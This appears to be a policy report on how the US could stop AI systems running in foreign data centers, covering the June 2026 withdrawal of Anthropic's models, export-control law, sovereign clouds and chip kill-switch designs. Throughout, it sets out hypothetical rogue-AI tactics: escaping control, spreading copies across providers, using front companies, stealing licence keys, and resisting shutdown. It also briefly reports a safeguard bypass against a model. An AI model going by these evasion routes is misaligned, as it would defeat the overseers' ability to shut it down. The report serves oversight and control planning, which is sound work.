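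Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of Stargate UAE and the largest Saudi plans. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE alone will cost $37.9 billion, more than a tenth of the combined value of everything in the dataset. If OpenAI and Oracle run the site as announced, it would count as American-operated and raise the American share from 48% to about 53%. If G42 turned out to be the only real operator, including the site would lower the share to about 43%.

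Humain's plans could have a bigger effect. If it built 6 GW at the same cost per gigawatt and ran everything itself, it would add about $227 billion of investment with no American operator. The American share would drop to around a third, even with Stargate UAE counted as American. That calculation leaves out every other project companies have announced since 2024, including large American ones, so it shows only how sensitive the share is to a few Gulf campuses. Washington is also trying to extend its reach in the region, for example by asking two UAE firms, through a rule, to become US companies.

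The US government can order an American developer to stop its own model even when the model runs on servers rented from a foreign operator such as Humain. Statistics on who operates data centers do not capture these cases. This power should cover many of the most capable systems, since American companies develop most of them. It would not help with a stolen copy of a model, or with a rogue AI that had rented servers under a false name.

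### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government forced the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, which showed how quickly an order to a company can take effect. Anthropic had released both models on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners could use it.

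Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day of hurried talks followed.

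The two sides describe those talks differently. According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later found in tests that even some of its much weaker models could write the same demonstration code.

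At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a license to give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. HSF Kramer, a law firm, writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw, but the company obeyed. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

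On June 26, Commerce allowed a set of trusted American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of misuse. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

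Commerce could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. Commerce has often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls. He told Congress in July that the letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that a license application does, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also warned other AI companies that BIS has "tools at [its] disposal" if they do not cooperate with the government before releasing a model.

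### Whether the order was lawful

The legal dispute is over whether Anthropic exports anything when its servers answer a question from a person in Toronto. Export control law covers goods, software and technology. It also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for a worldwide order, since it is hard to see why a rule about Russian military intelligence should cut off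 civilian users in Portugal. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that "is informed" letters are an established tool but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

BIS's past advice is the best evidence against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS advised that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export as long as the provider does not hand over the technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Fable users never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

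Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill then went to a Senate committee, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

The government could reply that users can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release of technology, because the rules already allow something similar. Programmers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat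 giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a different argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could meet that definition. But the letter named the models and listed no dangerous outputs. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible and the question of remote access unsettled. On access alone, the critics seem to have the better argument, because the government would have to abandon advice that companies have followed for more than 15 years.

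Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that Congress had not authorized such a sweeping step and that access to a model's answers counts as access to information, which sanctions law protects. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide. No court appears to have ruled on the main question.

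OpenAI cannot run a model in an Abu Dhabi data center without first sending the weights there, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. But a license requirement mainly forbids new transfers and does not clearly oblige a company to switch off a model whose weights have already arrived. In June, Commerce had forbidden Anthropic to answer foreign users' prompts, so the company could comply only by stopping. If a rogue AI were quietly training a successor in Abu Dhabi, it might have no users, and Washington would need a different kind of order to stop it. The bill on rogue models that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026 might provide one if it becomes law and covers copies abroad.

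A company that knew its own model had gone rogue would probably not wait for that order. Legal compulsion matters most when the company disagrees with the government about the danger, as Anthropic did in June.

### From withdrawing a model to stopping a data center

The June case is good evidence that a government can get a company to withdraw a model worldwide within hours, even on a Friday evening and over the company's objections. The withdrawal covered copies that Anthropic offered through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it did not depend on Anthropic owning the servers.

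The Fable case is much weaker evidence about shutting down a site abroad. Anthropic stopped offering a product through systems that it and its close partners controlled. No local operator had to do anything, and no host government had a reason to interfere. The chips stayed on and could run other Anthropic models, which the order did not affect. Anthropic also kept the weights, which is why it could bring Fable back in a day.

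A stolen copy of Fable 5 on a server in Dubai would have kept running through all 18 days, even if Anthropic had closed every account it had. An escaped model trying to avoid shutdown would be at least as hard to reach, whereas the Fable 5 that Anthropic withdrew in June did not resist.

The shutdown also affected far more people than the government had targeted. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. This would matter little in a real emergency, when officials would want every copy stopped, but the disruption to customers might make officials slow to act on early or uncertain signs of one. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect nationality data, according to HSF Kramer. It may therefore be able to follow a similar order more narrowly.

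### Companies that cut off foreign customers

Companies have also cut off customers abroad without an order from their home government. These cases show how far a company can control its accounts and how a customer can get around that control.

In 2021 AWS shut down accounts linked to NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus spyware lets governments read messages on a target's phone and switch on its microphone. Amnesty International's researchers had traced Pegasus to servers at several hosting companies and concluded that NSO mainly used European data centers run by American hosts, as Data Center Dynamics reported. AWS could therefore act against an Israeli customer from the United States without help from any European government. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) cites the case as an example of the power that comes with controlling hardware.

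How fast AWS acted is less clear. Amnesty told the company about its findings in May 2021, according to The Wire, and AWS announced the shutdown only when the report came out in July. AWS said it moved quickly after learning of the activity but gave no date.

Amnesty also linked NSO to servers at two other American hosts, DigitalOcean and Linode, and at companies based in Europe. At the time of the report, DigitalOcean and Linode had reportedly not stopped working with NSO, and Linode said it could not confirm Amnesty's claims. A rogue AI could spread its copies across several providers in the same way. A government would then have to identify every provider and send its orders to all of them at the same time, because closing the accounts at one would warn the AI to move.

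Microsoft's suspension of services to Nayara Energy in July 2025 shows what can happen when the customer goes to a local court. Nayara runs one of India's largest refineries, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, and Microsoft cut off its services later that month. Employees lost their email and access to company data they needed for daily work, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara switched to Rediff, an Indian email provider, so that staff could keep in touch.

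Nayara also sued in the Delhi High Court. It argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend service, and that Microsoft was applying European rules in a country where they had no force. The court issued notice on July 28. Two days later, Microsoft restored all services shortly before the hearing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* (2025). The judges never decided whether the suspension had been lawful, but they allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred.

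Microsoft did not explain why it reversed its decision, and it was also in talks with the EU. The lawsuit probably mattered, because Nayara bought its services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which must obey Indian courts. Microsoft also has a large business in India to protect. An American company that cut off a tenant in the Gulf could face the same pressure to restore service. If the tenant were a rogue AI's front company, a judge who had not heard about the danger might treat the case as an ordinary contract dispute.

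### When the host country forbids it

A company's home government can order it to shut down a data center while the host government orders it to keep the center running. American courts have dealt with similar conflicts many times, usually over data.

The best-known case began in December 2013, when a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. The emails were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that nobody had to go to Ireland because Microsoft's staff could fetch the emails from a computer in the United States. Two lower-court judges sided with the government, but an appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016 because Congress had not said that the law behind the warrant applied abroad.

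Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court had ruled, and the court dismissed the case as moot a month later. According to DIGIT's summary, the act lets American authorities compel US companies to provide data even when they store it in another country. The company must have possession, custody or control of the data.

The CLOUD Act covers only preserving and disclosing data, so it gives no power to order a shutdown. But its test, whether the company controls the data, would be a sensible model for a shutdown law. Under such a law, a court could order a company's headquarters to take any step within its power, including turning off a server in Dublin or Abu Dhabi. A government would need clear authority before a rogue AI emergency, because legislation can take years. More than four years passed between the warrant in the Microsoft Ireland case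 and the CLOUD Act.

The act lets a company ask a judge to cancel or narrow a demand if complying would break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, provided the customer is not American and does not live in the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements in force, but the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia do not appear to. For data in those four countries, a judge would apply older principles, weighing the two governments' interests and the hardship for the company.

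A foreign law that forbids compliance does not reliably excuse a company in an American court. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records in an investigation of North Korean finance, even though the banks said Chinese law forbade it. A judge would probably be even less willing to excuse a company that left a dangerous AI running because a host government had told it to.

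The host state can be just as firm, and the data center is on its territory. In 1965 the US Treasury ordered Fruehauf, a trailer manufacturer in Detroit, to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. Fruehauf owned about two thirds of the subsidiary and could normally control it. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and French judges put a temporary administrator in charge, who carried out the contract. Washington then dropped the matter because Fruehauf no longer controlled the subsidiary.

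A host government could do the same to the local subsidiary that runs a data center. It could appoint an administrator, order the staff to restart the servers and threaten to arrest anyone who obeyed headquarters. The company's best chance of complying with the shutdown order would be to turn the site off before the host learned of it. Local staff might then be able to restart the machines, but they could not load the original model if its weights were encrypted and the only key was in the United States. If G42 owned the chips, it could still run other models on them.

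Acting first can endanger the company's employees who are still in the country. A company with 200 engineers in Abu Dhabi might refuse to shut down a site remotely if it expected the police to arrest them for it. It could reduce the risk by moving them out first, but this would take time and might reveal the plan.

### Sites designed to keep running without headquarters

Some customers want data centers that a foreign headquarters cannot switch off. AWS has built one version, the European Sovereign Cloud, whose first region is in Brandenburg, Germany. AWS promises that nobody outside the EU will have operational control over it and that it could keep working indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. Only AWS employees living in the EU can operate it, a rule that AWS's *Design approach* identifies as a key difference from the company's ordinary regions. AWS also says the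 cloud could keep running if the United States restricted software exports.

If these promises hold, American engineers would be unable to shut down the European data centers remotely. The US government could order Amazon in Seattle to tell its European subsidiary to shut them down, but people living under European law would have to carry out the instruction. They might refuse, as Fruehauf's French directors did.

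The site still depends partly on the United States because AWS's global teams develop its software. InfoQ (2026) asked whether the system relies on licenses, updates or control software that someone outside the EU could revoke. Washington's remaining leverage depends on the answer. Cutting off updates would weaken the site over months, which is too slow to stop a rogue AI. A hidden command in an update could work much faster, but customers would stop trusting AWS once they learned that such commands existed. AWS has gone further in China, where independent Chinese companies operate its regions.

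Microsoft has made a different promise to its European customers. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, pledged that if any government ordered the company to suspend cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure" in court, Fortune reported. If Microsoft lost, European partners could use a copy of its code stored in Switzerland to keep services running. A hospital in Munich has good reason to want this protection in a trade dispute. But the pledge, as reported, makes no exception for an AI emergency, and even a few days in court could give a rogue AI the time it needed.

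Gulf governments may ask for similar guarantees as their sites grow. A company could agree and still keep a narrow emergency switch, such as one that works only if both its own safety staff and a named official in the host country approve. Without such an exception, the UAE would be the only government able to quickly shut down a sovereign cloud in Abu Dhabi.

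## Export licenses and chip-level controls as leverage

Even data centers that no American company runs usually contain American-designed chips, which remain subject to US export law after they leave the country. But most export rules govern sales and deliveries, so they give Washington a lot of influence over a site that is waiting for chips and much less over one that already has them.

### How export control follows a chip abroad

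The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within one foreign country. The rules also cover chips that have never been in the United States. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, but US law applies to them because their makers use American technology.

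Any of these movements may need an export license, a government permit to send controlled goods or technology abroad. A license can carry conditions that apply long after delivery. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set new conditions for some chip sales to China. According to the Federal Register, one requires the recipient to screen its customers and block remote access by unauthorized parties. BIS could also use a license condition to require a data center in Johor to install and test a shutdown system. Licenses are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any already contain such a condition.

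BIS can fine a company that breaks the rules. Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil penalty at $374,474 per violation, and the law allows twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Willful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars other companies from supplying the offender with American equipment or servicing what it already has. Fines are hard to collect from a company with no American assets, so for many foreign operators the main threat is losing future supplies.

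A chip that stays in the same rack, doing the same work for the same user, does not need a new license. The main exception is General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to use, store or service an item if they know of an export violation connected with it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* reports BIS's warning that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking this prohibition, because Huawei had probably developed or produced the chips in violation of US rules. Continuing to run a chip can therefore be illegal under US law, but only if there has been an export violation, and a rogue AI on lawfully supplied chips in Abu Dhabi would not create one merely by being dangerous.

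Russian airlines show what can happen to imported equipment after the supplier's government restricts its owner. In March 2022 BIS listed about 100 aircraft that had flown into Russia without permission and warned that anyone who refueled or repaired them could violate General Prohibition Ten. It then issued denial orders against Aeroflot and other airlines. The planes became risky to fly abroad, but they kept flying inside Russia. The Russian government let airlines re-register leased aircraft, and mechanics took parts from other planes. Russian airlines carried about 95 million passengers in 2022, only 14% fewer than the year before.

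A data center would probably hold out at least as well because, unlike an aircraft, it never has to land in another country. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days from faulty chips or their memory. At that rate, a site with no spare parts could still have about 91% of its chips working after a year, even if every fault destroyed a chip.

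### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

BIS's July 10 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, lets certain organizations in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a license. They are the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. A shipment still needs a license unless the recipient and every end user are among these organizations.

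The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they have to apply to keep their status. The Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule does not define what becoming a US company involves.

The rule would not require G42 to switch off chips it received before the deadline. If its approval lapsed, G42 would need permission for later deliveries, including replacements. Epoch AI projects that the first two buildings of Stargate UAE will hold only about an eighth of the site's planned computing capacity. A threat to withhold the remaining chips could put strong pressure on G42 in April 2027. Once the site is full, G42 could ignore such a threat until it wanted the next generation of chips.

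Washington can stop deliveries before April. The approvals do not override part 744 of the regulations, which contains rules on dangerous uses and users. Several of those rules let BIS impose a license requirement by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. But by dropping the license requirement for G42, BIS gave up the usual way to attach conditions, such as a tested shutdown procedure. It could ask for such a procedure when G42's approval comes up for renewal.

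If G42 reincorporated in the United States, its change of nationality may matter more for a shutdown than the chips, because the US government could give orders directly to the chips' likely owner. Reincorporating alone would not change who controls the company, however.

### The May 2026 guidance on chips already delivered

Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company's data center is elsewhere. In 2025, BIS caused confusion about this requirement by announcing that it would not enforce a later rule that had absorbed it. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the requirement still applied. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license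 requirement for exports* (2026), warned that exporters face strict liability, which means they can break the rule without knowing that a customer has a Chinese parent.

Some data centers had already received chips without the required license. BIS wrote that, "until further notice," its guidance does not require "bona fide operators" who otherwise follow the rules to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* interprets this as apparent relief from General Prohibition Ten. BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say when it would issue further guidance (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

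The guidance does not shut down any site, but it leaves BIS free to withdraw the relief. If it did, an operator in Malaysia that knew its chips had arrived unlawfully might be breaking US law by continuing to run them. Of the three measures, this comes closest to a power to stop installed chips. It would help against a rogue AI only if the AI were running on chips involved in an export violation. Even then, a foreign operator might ignore the notice, though its American suppliers and engineers would find that much harder.

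### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without taking delivery of them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since November 19, requires a license to supply advanced chips to any foreign data center that the supplier knows will provide such companies with a lot of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," BIS's measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Data centers networked to work as one count together toward the limit.

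*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely reverse BIS's old position that remote access is not an export.

The rule also covers chips that are already in place. If a data center starts selling that much computing power to a Chinese company after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. The owner or operator then needs a license, even if it took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were providing these services before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

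An operator can comply by dropping its Chinese customer and renting the same chips to someone else, so the rule can end a tenant's access without requiring the site to shut down. The stated penalty for existing services also concerns future exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable, so operators may fight attempts to punish them for past services.

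BIS could adapt the idea for a rogue AI. A new rule could make it a prohibited use to run a system that its developer no longer controls. Once the operator knew that the developer had lost control, it would need a license, which BIS could refuse to grant. Anyone who then serviced the chips would risk violating General Prohibition Ten. BIS does not appear to have proposed this, and the November rule instead loosened controls on model weights by removing them from the control list. They had been added in January 2025 by a rule that BIS never enforced. The United States therefore no longer specifically requires a license to send a model's weights to a foreign site.

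The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. A Malaysian company building a data center in Johor will have to apply, so BIS can set conditions on the new chips. BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. To avoid those penalties, a host government might choose to order a site to change its behavior.

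### How remote disablement would work

Engineers have proposed building a cutoff into the chips themselves. The simplest version is a stop command sent over the network, but a chip that never receives the command keeps running, so an owner could defeat it by disconnecting the chip from the network.

Other designs avoid this by making the chip stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed hardware controls, including one by the researcher James Petrie that would work roughly like this:

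1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to whoever issues its licenses.
2. The issuer decides how much more computing to allow, and signs a license containing the random number with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key stored permanently in its silicon. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old license.
4. The chip counts down its allowance as it computes. At zero, it blocks circuits that it cannot work without.

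Petrie proposes spreading these checks across the chip in as many as 10,000 security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together the blocks would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. Someone who wanted to physically disable the mechanism would have to tamper with a great many of them.

If a chip loses its connection, it runs until its allowance is gone. If the allowance covers 30 days at full load, a cutoff could take up to 30 days, or 15 on average if the emergency comes at a random point in the cycle. Daily licenses would cut the wait to at most a day, but then a damaged cable or a fault at the issuer could also stop every chip within a day. A sensible compromise would combine longer licenses with a signed stop command that stops connected chips immediately. Disconnected chips would stop when their allowance ran out.

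Whoever holds the secret key decides whether the chips run. The holder could be Nvidia, the US government, the host government or several parties together. A thief who copied the key could issue valid licenses, and nobody could change the matching public key in chips already in use. A rogue AI would have a strong reason to steal the secret key, so the issuer would need to keep it on isolated hardware.

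An owner who expected a cutoff could stockpile licenses, tamper with the chips or their firmware, or buy chips without the mechanism. Another design, FlexHEG, puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a protected enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure, and the design's effect on the chip's speed is unknown.

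Ansari argues that designers should aim to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, because perfect protection is unrealistic. This makes sense for a treaty, where inspectors who find a broken seal can report it. It helps less in a rogue AI emergency, when governments might discover the tampering only after the cutoff has failed.

Remote locks already work on other machines. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that the dealer tracked the machines to Chechnya and locked them remotely. The thieves could not start them, but had reportedly found consultants to try to bypass the lock. A state that wanted to bypass the locks on a $38 billion data center could afford much more skilled help.

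### What exists and what Congress may require

Nvidia has denied that its chips contain an off switch, and the related features that do exist are mostly for monitoring.

| Control | What it could do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Measure how much computing a chip does | Already in H100s |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Show customers how their chips are performing, and possibly which country they are in | Nvidia announced it in December 2025 |
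| Location checks | Help find smuggled or moved chips | Nvidia plans to require them from certain overseas cloud providers |
| Off-switch blocks | Stop a chip when its license runs out | Proposal |
| Guarantee processor | Monitor a chip and enforce limits on it | Proposal |

The cheapest way to build an off switch would be to adapt the existing counters so that the chip stops when it reaches a maximum set by its license. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for debugging. The more secure designs lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work started in January 2027, the first chips would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. Stargate UAE's 1 GW cluster should be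 finished before then, so probably none of its chips would have the feature.

Location checks are much closer to deployment. Nvidia announced a wider export control program on November 30, according to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that certain overseas cloud providers will have to verify where their chips are.

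One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not answer a server there in less than 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. This check would not stop a chip from running, but governments could use it to work out which country to contact.

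The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks more common. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require exported chips to have a mechanism that helps show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Signal timing and periodic inspections would both qualify. Rehman points out that smugglers who knew when an inspection was coming could move the chips first.

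That requirement covers future exports, re-exports and transfers of chips. A chip already running in Abu Dhabi would not need the mechanism if it stayed with the same user for the same use. The mechanism is also meant for locating chips, not disabling them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's new program for cloud providers makes his account more believable, at least for location checks.

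The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding chip measures to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last needed to attach three export control bills. The main one would block sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since it was one of three under consideration in November. Congress had not passed the defense bill by December 5, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

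### Who should hold the switch

An off switch in every advanced chip would give a few countries power over other countries' infrastructure. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML. If those chips needed regular permission to run, whoever controlled the licenses could shut down banks, hospitals and ministries that depended on the chips. A promise to use the switch only against a rogue AI would not reassure Malaysia much in a trade dispute, because the licensor could still shut down its chips by refusing to renew their licenses. Nvidia has also argued that kill switches would help hackers.

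Chip-producing states already have power over foreign data centers because they can stop supplying them with chips. But a site can keep most of its chips running for a year or more without new supplies, so a switch that could shut them down within minutes would greatly increase that power.

A better reply is to limit the switch to chips in very large AI clusters, so that a hospital's own servers would never need a license. This would protect many ordinary users, though not a hospital that rents computing power from a large cluster. Petrie and colleagues recommend building the guarantee processor on open-source security hardware, which could also help because buyers could inspect it more easily for hidden functions, but it would not protect a host from the switch it already knew about.

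Sharing the keys deals with the objection more directly. If a chip needs signatures from at least *k* of *n* key holders to keep running, it stops only when at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them refuse. If the United States and the UAE are the only key holders and both must sign, either can stop the chips alone, or threaten to. If one signature is enough, neither can shut the site down without the other. With a neutral third key holder and a requirement for two signatures, stopping the chips takes any two of the three.

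This last arrangement seems the fairest, but Washington would need at least one other key holder's agreement to stop a rogue AI this way. Host governments might also prefer chips without a switch, such as Huawei's, despite BIS's warning about using them. Ansari expects a few manufacturers to dominate the market for about as long as it would take to develop and deploy the secure designs.

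## What agreements between governments say about shutting a site down

A host government and a home government could agree in advance how to stop a dangerous AI system, so that they would not have to argue about jurisdiction while it was running. The United States has made AI deals with the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and signed a trade agreement with Malaysia. These governments do not appear to have published anything that obliges any of them to shut down a data center. But the full texts of the three Gulf deals are not public, so they could contain a shutdown provision.

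| Agreement | Legal status | Is the text public? | Security duties | US access or inspection | Suspending or stopping operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE AI framework, May 2025 | Framework between governments; binding force unclear | No, only a short statement | "Joint commitments" and US security standards, with no public list of either | A joint working group monitors progress; any right to enter sites is unpublished | None announced |
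| US–Saudi AI memorandum and Strategic AI Partnership, November 2025 | Both signed; binding force unclear | No, only official summaries | Protection of US technology from foreign influence; security conditions on Humain's chips | Humain has to report; any right to enter sites is unpublished | None announced |
| US–Qatar AI deal, November 2026 | Deal between governments; binding force unclear | No, only a press release | Rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks | BIS monitors compliance; its methods are unpublished | None announced |
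| Pax Silica declarations, from December 2025 | Political statements of shared aims | Yes | General aims on supply chains and sensitive technology | None apparent | None apparent |
| US–Malaysia trade agreement, October 2025 | Signed, but apparently not in force | Yes | Alignment with US export controls; cooperation on US sanctions lists | None in the main text | None in the main text; either side can end the agreement on 180 days' notice |

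### What is known about the Gulf deals

In a four-paragraph public statement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the two governments promise to protect critical technologies through "a set of joint commitments" and to hold the Abu Dhabi campus to "robust US security standards." They list neither the commitments nor the standards. They also gave themselves 30 days to set up a working group to carry out the framework and monitor progress. That group would be an obvious place to negotiate a shutdown procedure, but neither government seems to have published anything about its work.

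Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the agreement contained strong security guarantees, according to The National (2025), which described them as a way to keep the computing power out of the wrong hands. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the arrangement a "gold standard," but outsiders cannot check that description without seeing the commitments. A deal could be excellent at keeping chips away from smugglers without requiring anyone to turn the chips off.

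Saudi Arabia signed two documents with the United States during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. AGSI's *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation* quotes a White House fact sheet on the first, a memorandum that gives the kingdom American AI systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence." A day later, the two countries' foreign ministers signed the second, the Strategic AI Partnership, which covers the supply of advanced chips. AGSI analyst Robert Mogielnicki could not tell whether the governments had privately agreed on a longer schedule of deliveries or Washington had kept the first batch small to preserve its leverage.

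In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, Commerce allowed Humain and G42 to buy that first batch, the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements." Commerce did not publish the requirements. If they include regular reports on who is using the chips, those reports could help investigators find where a rogue AI was running but would not stop it.

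The Qatar deal is the most specific of the three. It authorizes up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence," the department's current name for AI.) The deal sets rules on who can enter the sites or log in remotely, and requires operators to check who their customers are. BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis," though the announcement does not mention inspectors. Commerce compares these requirements to those in its earlier deals in the region, which suggests that the UAE and Saudi documents have similar ones.

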